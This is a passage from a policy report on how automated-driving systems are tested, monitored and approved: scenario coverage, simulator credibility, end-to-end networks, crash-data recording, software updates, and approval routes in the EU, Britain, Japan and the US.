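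Engineers then decide how severe a version of each type the system must handle. As in R157, the system must avoid crashes that are "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable". A crash counts as preventable if a competent and careful driver could have avoided it. Recordings of real traffic help determine what is foreseeable.

For example, suppose that in recorded traffic, almost every cut-in at a closing speed of 10 m/s leaves a gap of at least 5 m. Under R157's formula, the system must avoid a crash if the gap is more than 11.8 m. Gaps between 5 m and 11.8 m are foreseeable, but the formula doesn't require the system to avoid a crash, though it should still brake to reduce the impact. Engineers might treat gaps below 5 m as unforeseeable.

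Someone has to decide how rare an event must be to count as unforeseeable. If each of 10,000 robotaxis meets 20 cut-ins a day, the fleet will meet a one-in-a-million cut-in every five days on average. Ciuffo and colleagues describe foreseeability as a continuum and set no threshold. They recommend including unlikely scenarios in the risk analysis, even if engineers then label them implausible, so that nobody omits one by accident.

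Their guidance suggests collecting scenarios from expert analysis, crash records and test drives, then combining their features to find new ones. Ten features, such as the weather, the road surface and the speed of a cyclist, give nearly 10 million combinations if each has five possible values. The guidance doesn't explain how to reduce these to a manageable set of tests.

Annex 7 of R185 covers scenarios. Its working title in GlobalAutoRegs refers to "behavioural competencies", meaning what the car has to be able to do in its domain. If the robotaxi's domain includes junctions without traffic lights, the car must be able to turn across oncoming traffic, and the company needs scenarios that test this. The tables in the matching annex to GTR 26 contain some numbers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in May 2026 the drafters proposed a deceleration of 4 m/s² for two entries that involve falling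 back to a mitigated risk condition.

The manufacturer must also explain how it measures coverage and what target it has set. As quoted by Foretellix, R185 requires "reasonable coverage" of the operational design domain and its boundaries, but sets no percentage. A percentage would mean little unless every company divided traffic into scenarios the same way. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, found that 37 types of scenario described 99.4% of American crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. One type is a vehicle going straight ahead and hitting a pedestrian. Uber could have covered that type by testing with ordinary pedestrians, and still missed how its software responded to a woman pushing a bicycle.

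China has proposed a more detailed list for testing whether cars follow traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a method with 12 driving tasks and 398 criteria, which testers check in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads. A fixed list makes cars easier to compare, but a company can also train its system specifically to meet the listed criteria.

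*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the common assumption that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. For example, a robotaxi might brake for a child at 50 km/h but try to steer around the same child at 40 km/h and hit a parked car, a failure that testing only the highest speed would miss.

### Whether the simulator is realistic

The authority also has to decide whether the simulator is credible. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend examining how the company manages it, what it models and leaves out, whether the code works correctly, and whether its results match real tests. They adapt NASA scales that run from 0 to 4. On the scale for how well results match reality, 0 means too little evidence, and 4 means all the simulator's outputs agree with the real system across its full range of operation.

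One way to compare a simulated signal s with the real signal r, such as the car's braking at each moment, is to calculate separate errors for size and timing:

M = √(Σs² / Σr²) − 1

P = (1/π) arccos(Σsr / √(Σs² × Σr²))

M is zero if the simulated braking is as strong overall as the real braking, and P is zero if the two have the same shape and timing. The total error is √(M² + P²). Suppose the real robotaxi brakes from 50 km/h as hard as the simulated one, but starts 0.2 s later. It travels 2.8 m further, but comparing only the peak force would show no error. If both brake steadily for two seconds, M is 0 and P is about 0.14.

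Ciuffo and colleagues set no maximum error for simulators, because simulators and their uses vary too much. The company has to justify its own limit. It should also compare the simulator with real tests that it did not use for tuning, and state the conditions of the comparison. A simulator that matches the car on a dry track at 30 km/h may be inaccurate for wet streets at 50 km/h.

A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools under GTR 26. An earlier draft also required them to estimate numerical errors and explain differences between simulated and real results, according to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. rFpro sells simulation software, so it benefits if manufacturers must do more of this work.

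Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how well one simulator predicted a real automated car's behaviour. They simulated scenarios involving a pedestrian and repeated a selection on a Californian test track. Of the track runs based on unsafe simulations, 62.5% were unsafe, compared with 6.7% of those based on safe simulations. The simulator was therefore good at finding situations worth testing, but some of the runs it predicted to be safe were not. The study was small, and a better simulator might do better, but a manufacturer that relies on millions of simulated runs needs to know how often its own simulator wrongly predicts that a run will be safe.

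### What confirmatory tests can reveal

Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let the assessor run the authority's confirmatory tests in a simulator, choosing scenarios within the car's domain, at its edge or outside it. The assessor could check, for example, whether the robotaxi stops safely when it starts to snow. A test in the manufacturer's own simulator can expose a misreported result but will repeat any mistake in the simulator, whereas a track test can expose both.

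SAE International proposed in April 2026 that confirmatory tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for road tests, which nobody can repeat exactly (GlobalAutoRegs). A related proposal would allow an assessor who notices a missing scenario to ask the manufacturer for more evidence (GlobalAutoRegs). This seems useful, because an assessor may spot a gap in the reasoning that a few test runs would not reveal.

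A later proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the manufacturer repeat any test the car appears to have failed. If the result was the same, the manufacturer would have to fix the problem and provide evidence. If it was different, the two sides would discuss the difference and agree on what to do next.

Repeating a failed test could miss an intermittent fault. Suppose the robotaxi fails to stop for a dummy in 5% of runs, and the authority sees one of these failures. If the manufacturer repeats the test once, the car has a 95% chance of passing. The manufacturer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again. The authority and the manufacturer should therefore agree on the number of repeats in advance, or the manufacturer could dismiss a real fault as a fluke.

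### When one network does the driving

Traditional driving software has separate modules that detect and classify objects, predict where they will go, plan a path, and control the steering and brakes. An end-to-end system replaces most or all of these modules with one large neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. Engineers train the network on many examples of driving instead of writing rules for each situation.

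A modular system is easier to check because engineers can test each module separately. They can, for example, require the detection module to report a pedestrian 60 m away and test just that. An end-to-end network may have no output labelled "pedestrian" to test. Separate outputs also help crash investigators. Because Uber's system recorded its classifications, the NTSB could show how the software had repeatedly misclassified the woman in Tempe. An end-to-end system might leave investigators with only the sensor data and the car's movements. Some companies also train their networks to report the objects around the car, but the network may not base its decisions on the objects it reports.

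In *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) of the Dutch authority RDW explain why end-to-end driver assistance may not meet all of R171. Engineers can't always hold such a system to specific limits, and it may not behave the same way when a tester repeats a test. For example, a programmer can cap how sharply the car turns in a traditional planner, but a neural network only learns to stay below the cap most of the time. The company can add a conventional program that blocks sharper turns, but then has to show that the block is safe, since a sharper turn might sometimes avoid a crash.

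Problems in a learned driving model are also harder to fix in isolation. A programmer can change a rule about jaywalkers without touching the rest of the code, but retraining a network on more jaywalkers may change how it behaves at roundabouts. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of draft text from a UN group on AI, regulated vehicle systems don't learn while on the road, and retraining creates a new version that needs validating again. The company therefore knows which version it tested, but may have to repeat many of the tests after retraining.

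### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of data and models

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the methods of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It mainly covers the risk that an AI component's wrong or inadequate output makes the vehicle dangerous. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

The company first works out what the AI component must do for the vehicle to be safe, then sets requirements for the data. If the robotaxi drives at night, the training data must include enough night-time examples of people in dark clothing, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles. The labels must be accurate, and the company should keep test data separate from training data. If it trains and tests the network on different pictures from the same trip, the network may do well because its training data included the same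 street.

The specification also covers the choice of model, safety analysis, testing and monitoring after release. The company has to argue that these measures together make the remaining risk acceptable. The specification sets no minimum number of images or maximum error rate, so an assessor still has to judge whether, say, 500 images of wheelchair users are enough.

A safety standard for machine-learned components is probably easier to apply to a pedestrian detector than to an end-to-end system. Engineers can give a detector a narrow requirement, such as missing no more than a certain share of pedestrians within 60 m. When a single network does all the driving, the requirement becomes "drive safely", and the engineers still have to define what that means. The standard's data requirements are still useful, because an end-to-end network depends on its training examples even more than a detector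 does.

### Japan, the Netherlands and China

In October 2026 Japan proposed how the UN drafting group should deal with end-to-end systems under R185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, Japan lists advantages of these systems, including more flexible responses to traffic and less need for expensive detailed maps. It is also concerned that people can't easily see how the network makes decisions, that tests may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan wants the group to identify the main issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments. Meanwhile, a company would have to use its safety case to persuade the authority that its system is safe.

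The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would regulate how a company collects data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and for reapproving model updates.

That would save a lot of work, but the second saving is risky. A company can follow a good process and still produce a worse model, and retraining may change the car's behaviour in unexpected situations. The proposal also fits poorly with the UN AI group's draft text, which calls for a new assessment after retraining. An audit could reasonably replace some checks on small changes if the auditor also saw test results for the updated model, but it would be weak evidence for a completely new model.

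China has gone further into the technical detail. On 10 November it published six draft guidance documents, listed in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, with comments due by 10 December 2026:

- Developing end-to-end models (plan 20262491-Z-339).
- Testing driving systems with end-to-end architectures (20262492-Z-339).
- Technical requirements and tests for driving systems that use AI (20262496-Z-339).
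- AI risk assessment and governance (20262494-Z-339).
- AI data security (20262495-Z-339).
- AI information security (20262493-Z-339).

These will be advisory even in their final form, but they give Chinese engineers and testers a common starting point while the UN group is still deciding which questions to ask. The UN's separate AI group plans to submit its own reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

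### Technology-neutral or specific rules

R185 doesn't require modules, a neural network or any particular sensor. Siddartha Khastgir, a researcher who took part in the UN work, praised this "technology neutral" approach in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He expects the common rules to reduce the fragmentation that has confused developers and regulators.

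The main argument for neutral rules is that a pedestrian needs the robotaxi to stop, whatever software it uses. A rule that required a separate detection module could keep out a safer design without one. Specific rules also go out of date, as Tesla's need for exemptions from R171 showed.

The argument for specific rules starts with the fact that an authority can't measure rare failures before approval. It therefore also has to examine how the company built the system, and that examination depends on the technology. A reviewer can read the code of a traditional planner, but can learn very little from the numbers inside a trained network without the training data and test results. If the rules don't cover training data, one authority may examine it closely and another barely at all, though other countries have to accept both approvals.

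It makes sense to keep the driving requirements the same for every type of system and make the evidence requirements more specific. Every robotaxi would have to stop for a child who steps out from behind a van, but a company with an end-to-end system would also have to explain what its training data contained and how often repeated tests gave different results. The UN could put the technical details in guidance, which is easier to revise than a regulation, but the basic duty to provide this evidence would have to be in R185 itself.

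## Monitoring, data recording and software updates after approval

R185 requires part of the safety evidence to be gathered in the years after sale, because the rarest failures appear only once a large fleet is on the road. The robotaxi's safety case contains predictions, such as how often a camera will fail, and the company has to keep checking them against what happens in its cars. According to Sidley's summary of the draft global rules, the company's safety management system also faces periodic independent audits, both internal and external. If a prediction is wrong, the usual remedy is a software update, which raises the question of whether the car is still the one the authority approved.

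### What manufacturers have to report

The company monitors its cars continuously and reports the more serious findings to the authorities. The draft rules covered "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Annex 3 of R185 and Annex 1 of GTR 26 list the reportable occurrences. The draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, adds reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. This table gives illustrative examples of four kinds of occurrence.

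| Occurrence | What the draft guidance or proposals add | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical occurrence | Thresholds for which events count | The car hits and injures a cyclist |
| Failure to reach a mitigated risk condition | The car doesn't reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes | The car keeps driving after its laser scanner fails |
| Performance problem that poses an unreasonable risk | The car drives worse within its domain than normal variation explains | Ageing cameras detect pedestrians too late |
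| Maintenance or repair problem | One example is a workshop that ignores the manufacturer's instructions | A mechanic refits a radar at the wrong angle |

The proposal on performance problems, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also delete a reference to reduced safety margins. That seems unwise. If robotaxis start passing cyclists at 1 m instead of 1.5 m, they may not have hurt anyone yet, but monitoring should catch this kind of change early.

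Reporting deadlines differ between existing rules. Under R171, the manufacturer of a driver assistance system must notify the approval authority of a safety-critical occurrence "as soon as practical". The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles allow one month to report serious problems that the manufacturer has to fix, and also require a yearly report. The United States allows five days to report serious crashes.

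An authority can act on a report even if every car matches the approved type. R185 requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk, so a fleet that turns out to be dangerous no longer meets the regulation. The authority that granted the approval can then demand a correction and, if that fails, withdraw the approval. Under EU law, national authorities can also order recalls, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

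Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". This is slightly too pessimistic, since RDW already receives monthly reports from Tesla. However, no authority has yet monitored a fleet under R185.

The main weakness is that the company being monitored holds most of the data. It may leave something out of its reports, as Cruise did after its 2023 crash in San Francisco, or fail to notice a problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis for a software fault that let them pass stopped school buses. Cameras on school buses in Austin had recorded many of the violations. Authorities therefore need a way to receive evidence from other sources too.

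### What the car records

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the person or the system was driving, so R185 requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that in Great Britain the DSSAD record could show that the company legally responsible for the self-driving feature is liable, not the person in the driver's seat. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that if a robotaxi is empty, the driving system may be the "only witness".

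The storage system keeps two kinds of record, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first is a timestamped log of important events, such as someone switching the feature on or off, the car leaving its operational design domain, or a fallback. The second begins when an event such as a collision triggers it, and stores detailed data on the car's movements and what its sensors detected.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group responsible for recorders agreed that the detailed record must include images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so seven seconds of images would have included that moment. Images show what was in front of the car, but they may not be enough to explain why the software misjudged it.

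Many cars already have a crash recorder, called an event data recorder, which has a different purpose. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) covers these recorders.

| | Event data recorder | Data storage system for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How severe was the crash, and what did the driver do? | Was the system driving, and how did it respond? |
| What starts a record | An airbag deployment or a sudden change in speed | Routine events such as activation, and triggers such as a collision |
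| What it keeps | A few seconds of speed, braking and similar data | A log of events, plus detailed data and images around a trigger |

A record that starts only with a collision leaves out near misses. In a November 2025 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission included a trigger based on time to collision. If the threshold were 1 s, the robotaxi would save its data whenever it came within a second of hitting something, even if it then braked in time. If the threshold is too long, a car in dense traffic might fill its memory with harmless events.

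Under a guidance proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, investigators could retrieve recorded data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. A car with manual controls would also display when the automated driving feature was switched on or off, so a police officer could check at the roadside. Data protection law might limit access to the exact times.

National law largely determines who may read the rest of the data. OICA complained to GRVA in 2022 that R157 had no common rules on access, and that some countries wanted cars to store extra data such as location, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022). Location helps an investigator reconstruct a crash, but a long record of it reveals where someone lives, works and sees a doctor. Storing location only around a triggering event would keep most of that information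 private.

The records also need protection from tampering, since an owner or a company facing a lawsuit may want to change them. IEEE standard 1616.1 specifies a lock for the car's diagnostic port, according to GlobalSpec.

### Safety performance indicators

Crashes are too rare to give a company much early warning, so it also tracks safety performance indicators. These include lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as injuries, and leading indicators, which measure things that tend to come before harm, such as near misses. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs* argues that regulators need both, because a single measure based on crash statistics isn't enough.

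In October 2026, the European Commission used recorded American driving to test how well different measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs's listing. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, had an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision had one of 0.832.

This measure is the probability that an indicator gives a higher danger rating to a randomly chosen crash than to a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. It is about 88% for distance headway and about 83% for time to collision.

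An indicator with a score of 0.883 might, at one cut-off, catch 80% of crashes and also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, that cut-off would flag about 25,000 harmless stretches for every crash it caught, so far fewer than 88% of warnings would precede a crash. The indicator would be a poor alarm for a single trip, but a sudden rise in flagged stretches across a fleet could still be a useful warning.

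The scores also depend on when the measurement takes place. The gap is always tiny just before a rear-end collision, so a high score at that moment is weak evidence that the indicator would have given a warning five seconds earlier.

The scores also do not show that an automated fleet with shorter gaps will have more crashes, because a system that reacts faster may be safe at a gap that would be dangerous for a human driver. A manufacturer therefore has to show that an indicator predicts crashes for its own system before using it to claim that the system is safe.

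### When an update changes the approved type

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), which WP.29 adopted in 2020, regulates both the manufacturer's process for software updates and the way the car installs them.

1. The manufacturer obtains a certificate for its software update management system, which is valid for up to three years.
2. Before each update, it checks whether the new software could affect anything an authority has approved.
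3. If so, it asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one before it releases the update.
4. It gives the approved software an identification number, called an RXSWIN, and changes the number when the approval changes. An inspector can then check which approved software the car has.
5. The car verifies that the update is genuine. If installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

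An update that changes the colour of a robotaxi's passenger screen needs no new approval, while one that makes the car brake later for pedestrians clearly concerns the approved system. Cases in between are harder, such as a retrained network that drives better overall but worse at a few junctions.

R156 doesn't set a limit on how much an automated car's driving may change before the car counts as a new type. The UN group revising R185 has "system updates and thresholds" on its work list, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A threshold based on behaviour would make more sense than one based on lines of code, since changing one number can alter how hard the car brakes. The company would have to repeat enough tests to detect a change in behaviour.

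Small changes can also add up. If each update raised the crash rate by 1%, too small an increase for any test to detect, 50 updates would raise it by 64%. The company should therefore compare each new version with the version the authority originally approved, as well as the previous one.

Requiring a full review of every update would be dangerous too. If the company finds that its robotaxis fail to detect people in dark raincoats, every week of waiting exposes pedestrians to a known fault. Regulators could reasonably let the company release an urgent repair after a short check and complete the full assessment later, while new features wait for approval. The company could also install the update on 100 cars first, so that a mistake wouldn't reach all 10,000 at once.

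### The American crash-reporting order

The United States does not require approval before sale, so NHTSA relies more on monitoring vehicles afterwards. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance.

NHTSA revised the order in April 2025, and companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. For both kinds of system, a crash is reportable if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A crash after which a vehicle is towed away is also reportable for an automated driving system, but no longer for a Level 2 system. For automated cars, companies also report less serious crashes each month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

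The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) wants NHTSA to adopt the five-second window in R171. But if a driver takes over from a system that has steered into the wrong lane, struggles for six seconds and then crashes, a five-second window would miss the crash. The longer window also includes some crashes unrelated to the system, but investigators can set those aside later.

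The carmakers also want NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. NHTSA expects 3,704 of these a year, but the Alliance says that figure understates the work. Companies have to check every crash they hear about, including from media reports and unverified claims. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers reported an average of 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year to NHTSA under a separate programme. About half of new cars now offer Level 2 steering assistance, so the number of crashes to check will grow.

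Level 2 reports are a burden, but ending them would remove a major source of public evidence on supervised driving. The Alliance suggests relying instead on customer complaints and other existing reports, but these often don't show whether the system was on.

Its criticism of the data is stronger, because the order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. Twenty crashes could therefore come from a safe fleet that drives a lot or an unsafe one that drives little. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes in which an automated driving system had been on during the 30 seconds before impact. Without mileage, such an analysis can show how the crashes happened but not whether there were too many. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge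 what went wrong.

### Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can combine it with the crash reports. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers analysed the 56.7 million miles that the company's robotaxis had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. They used public crash records to compare the robotaxis with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

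The study covered crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's rate was significantly lower in all three categories. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% lower, and those involving cyclists 82% lower. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the study's 11 crash types.

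To make the comparison fair, the crash rates are based on crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but belongs in the record of both cars, so counting it only once would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo's researchers also raised the human injury rate by about 47%, because they assumed that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. This adjustment is debatable, but the reductions would still be large without it, at about 74% instead of 82% for cyclists and about 94% instead of 96% at junctions.

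Another objection is that the benchmark is the average driver, whereas R185 uses a competent and careful one. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average drivers, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%, which is still large.

The study provides much less evidence about deaths. Ordinary American traffic would have had less than one death over 56.7 million miles, so the robotaxis' record on deaths can't be statistically convincing. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calculates human crash rates for city streets and freeways, and how far a fleet must drive to show a significant difference. It cautions that a fleet's performance in minor crashes may not predict its performance in severe ones, because fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions.

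Waymo employees wrote the study, and the company supplied the mileage. The law requires companies to file the crash reports, which are public, so outsiders can check much of the work. An independent team should still repeat it with access to Waymo's own records. Even so, the study is strong evidence that Waymo's robotaxis had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets where they operated. It isn't evidence about other companies' cars, or about Waymo's in heavy snow.

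### Fleet data as a condition of approval

No fleet crash record exists when an authority approves the first car, but the authority could use one later to decide whether a small fleet may grow. Injury crashes are common enough for this. Suppose human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, and the robotaxis' true rate is two. Over 3 million miles, human drivers would have 12 crashes on average and the robotaxis six. If the robotaxis have six or fewer, the authority can be about 95% confident that their rate is lower than the human one. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover that distance in 150 days.

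The robotaxi in this example has only about a 61% chance of passing on the first attempt, because it might have seven or eight crashes through bad luck. The authority would have to decide in advance whether the company may keep driving until its results improve. If the company can check the total every week and stop when it passes, an unsafe fleet is much more likely to pass by luck.

The result also applies only to the software and the place the data came from. The method suits robotaxis better than privately owned Level 3 cars, which may drive themselves for only a few minutes a day, mostly in slow motorway traffic.

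A crash-rate requirement would be most useful alongside the safety case, with a limit on fleet size that rises as the evidence improves. An approval under R185 covers every car of the type, so a city might have to set the limit in its operating permit. The authority should also investigate each serious crash, however low the overall crash rate is.

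## Approval routes in major markets

Suppose a company builds an electric shuttle with eight seats and no steering wheel or pedals, and wants to run it along 5 km of ordinary streets between a railway station and a hospital. In late 2026, no single approval would allow this in all of the EU, Britain, Japan, the United States and China. In most of them, the company needs one approval for the vehicle and another for where it may run, often from different authorities.

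### The European Union and Germany

R185 isn't in force yet, so the company would apply under Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission limited these rules to three uses: transport within a predefined area, automated valet parking, and transport along a predefined route with fixed start and end points, which includes the shuttle.

A manufacturer can apply to KBA, Germany's federal vehicle authority, for EU type approval of a vehicle with a fully automated driving function. According to KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, the manufacturer first needs an assessment, including a certificate for its safety management system. It also submits a description of the vehicle and its driving function, along with the other documents the 2022 rules require.

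The shuttle's system must do all the driving, but someone on board or at a remote desk may help in limited ways. For example, if the shuttle has stopped because of a fault, that person may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

EU countries together may register no more than 1,500 shuttles of one type a year. The limit applies because the shuttle is approved under a small-series scheme, which exempts it from some ordinary vehicle rules. In 2022 the European Commission planned to finish requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) said it would lift the limit for valet parking that year and for the other uses by 2026. The March 2026 amendment lifted it only for valet parking, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (European Commission, 2026) then added valet parking to the list for ordinary, unlimited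 approval.

Parking came first partly because the UN's steering and braking rules already accommodated self-parking cars that also have ordinary controls, which the shuttle lacks.

The European Commission (2026) calls the limit the biggest remaining barrier in type approval, but also says that it far exceeds current deployment. Both can be true because a company starting with 50 shuttles wouldn't reach the limit, while one that wanted 10,000 of the same type would need almost seven years to register them.

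National traffic law is probably the bigger obstacle for now. The approval is valid throughout the EU, but each country decides whether automated vehicles may use its roads, and few have traffic rules that allow it, according to the European Commission.

Germany has allowed driverless shuttles since 2021. Under its Road Traffic Act, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and a state authority must approve the area where it will run, after consulting the municipality. The KBA may have established that the shuttle can handle junctions and rain, but the state authority has to consider the particular route, which might include a tram crossing or a school entrance. The operator must also appoint a technical supervisor, who can switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes.

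The company should be able to use R185 in the EU from early 2027. But R185 covers only the driving system, so the company would still need approval for the whole vehicle. The 1,500-vehicle limit comes from EU law, not R185, so R185 will help large fleets only if the Commission also lifts that limit.

### Britain

In Britain, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in addition to its type approval. The Act's safety test is based on careful and competent drivers. The authorisation names a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. This company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

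Because the shuttle has nobody on board who could drive, a licensed operator also has to oversee its journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The operator can be the manufacturer or another company, such as a bus company. The system relies on the company's own evidence, so the Act provides a useful safeguard by making it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

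The government aims to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought small commercial pilots forward to spring 2026, under a separate permit for automated passenger services. On this timetable, the company can't get full authorisation in late 2026 but can apply for this permit, which lasts up to five years. If the shuttle works like a taxi, the local taxi licensing authority must also consent.

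The permit lets the company carry paying passengers while the government is still writing the detailed rules. A pilot can reveal practical problems, such as how a wheelchair user boards without a driver's help. But passengers ride in vehicles that haven't yet passed the Act's full test, so the conditions of each permit matter a great deal.

### Japan

Japan also approves the vehicle separately from the service. Under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, the transport ministry checks the automated driving system against national safety standards and specifies the conditions in which it may drive, such as the route, top speed and weather.

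The operator then needs a permit under the Road Traffic Act, which has allowed driverless services since April 2023. The operator applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian body that oversees the police, and submits a plan for the service. The commission asks the local mayor's opinion before deciding. The operator must appoint a supervisor, on board or at a remote desk, to respond if the shuttle stops or crashes.

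The service must also improve the convenience or welfare of local residents. A hospital shuttle should easily meet this condition, while a private self-driving car wouldn't qualify for the permit. The condition makes sense for rural areas short of bus drivers, but it has little to do with safe driving.

The first service under these rules opened in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture, in May 2023. Its carts travel at up to 12 km/h along a 2 km path that used to be a railway line. In October 2023 one of them touched a parked bicycle, and the service stopped for several months.

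### The United States and objective standards

No US federal authority approves how a vehicle drives before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, none of which tests how well an automated system drives overall. The brake standard, for example, tests only how quickly a vehicle stops once braking begins. Covington (2026), a law firm, quotes NHTSA as saying that the standard doesn't address whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a particular driving scenario.

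By law, each standard must meet a safety need, be practicable and be "stated in objective terms", according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent back part of an airbag rule because it described the crash-test dummy too loosely to be objective. Two dummies could fit the description and give different results for the same car, so a manufacturer couldn't know in advance whether it complied.

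This problem is much worse for a safety case. One assessor might accept 400,000 km of test driving for the shuttle while another wants twice as much, and no instrument can show who is right. In type approval, the company can rely on the authority's decision. Under self-certification, the company would judge its own argument and could learn years later that NHTSA disagreed.

The requirement for a safety management system is also a poor fit because it covers how a company trains its staff and handles reported hazards, which are part of development. According to NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025), the Safety Act of 1966 requires the standards to regulate a vehicle's performance, not its design or development.

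Driving can be tested objectively in particular situations. In its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, NHTSA specified tests in which a car approaches another vehicle or a pedestrian dummy at set speeds and must stop without touching it. In March 2026 the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to turn into one or more safety standards. It could probably write similar tests for the shuttle, but they would cover only the situations specified. Carmakers prefer a duty to prepare a safety case and show it to NHTSA on request, but that would probably require a different kind of rule.

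### American exemptions and state permits

In the United States, an automated vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals can meet the existing standards and go on sale without any federal review of its driving. A shuttle without these controls can't meet the standards that require them for a human driver, so its manufacturer has to ask NHTSA for an exemption.

A special exemption allows vehicles to be used for research, demonstrations and a few similar purposes. From 2016 to 2025, NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for projects in 31 states. Vehicles built in the United States couldn't qualify until April 2025, which put American factories at a disadvantage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first exemption for an American-built vehicle in August 2025, and by the end of that year it covered all the purpose-built vehicles Zoox was running on public roads, according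 to NHTSA (2026). Zoox can't charge for rides under this exemption.

To collect fares, the shuttle company needs a general exemption. NHTSA can grant one if it would be in the public interest and at least one of these grounds applies:

- Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
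- It would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle without making the vehicle unreasonably less safe.
- Complying would prevent the sale of a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply.

The last ground fits the shuttle best. Except in hardship cases, a general exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years, and the company can apply to renew it.

Getting an exemption can take a long time. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle without manual controls, and withdrew the application in 2024 before NHTSA had made a decision. Zoox applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA received more than a hundred comments on that application. Many were supportive, including some from disability groups, but labour unions were critical. According to Covington, NHTSA still hadn't decided by late June 2026.

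On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a 30-day consultation on interim guidance for these applications, separate from its work on voluntary safety guidance. The interim guidance describes the information applicants should provide, because missing information has caused long delays. The agency used to set conditions once for a vehicle's whole life, but now it can issue an "operational authorization" and replace it later. The shuttle might start in daylight at 25 mph on its hospital route, then get permission to run at night once the company has evidence that it can.

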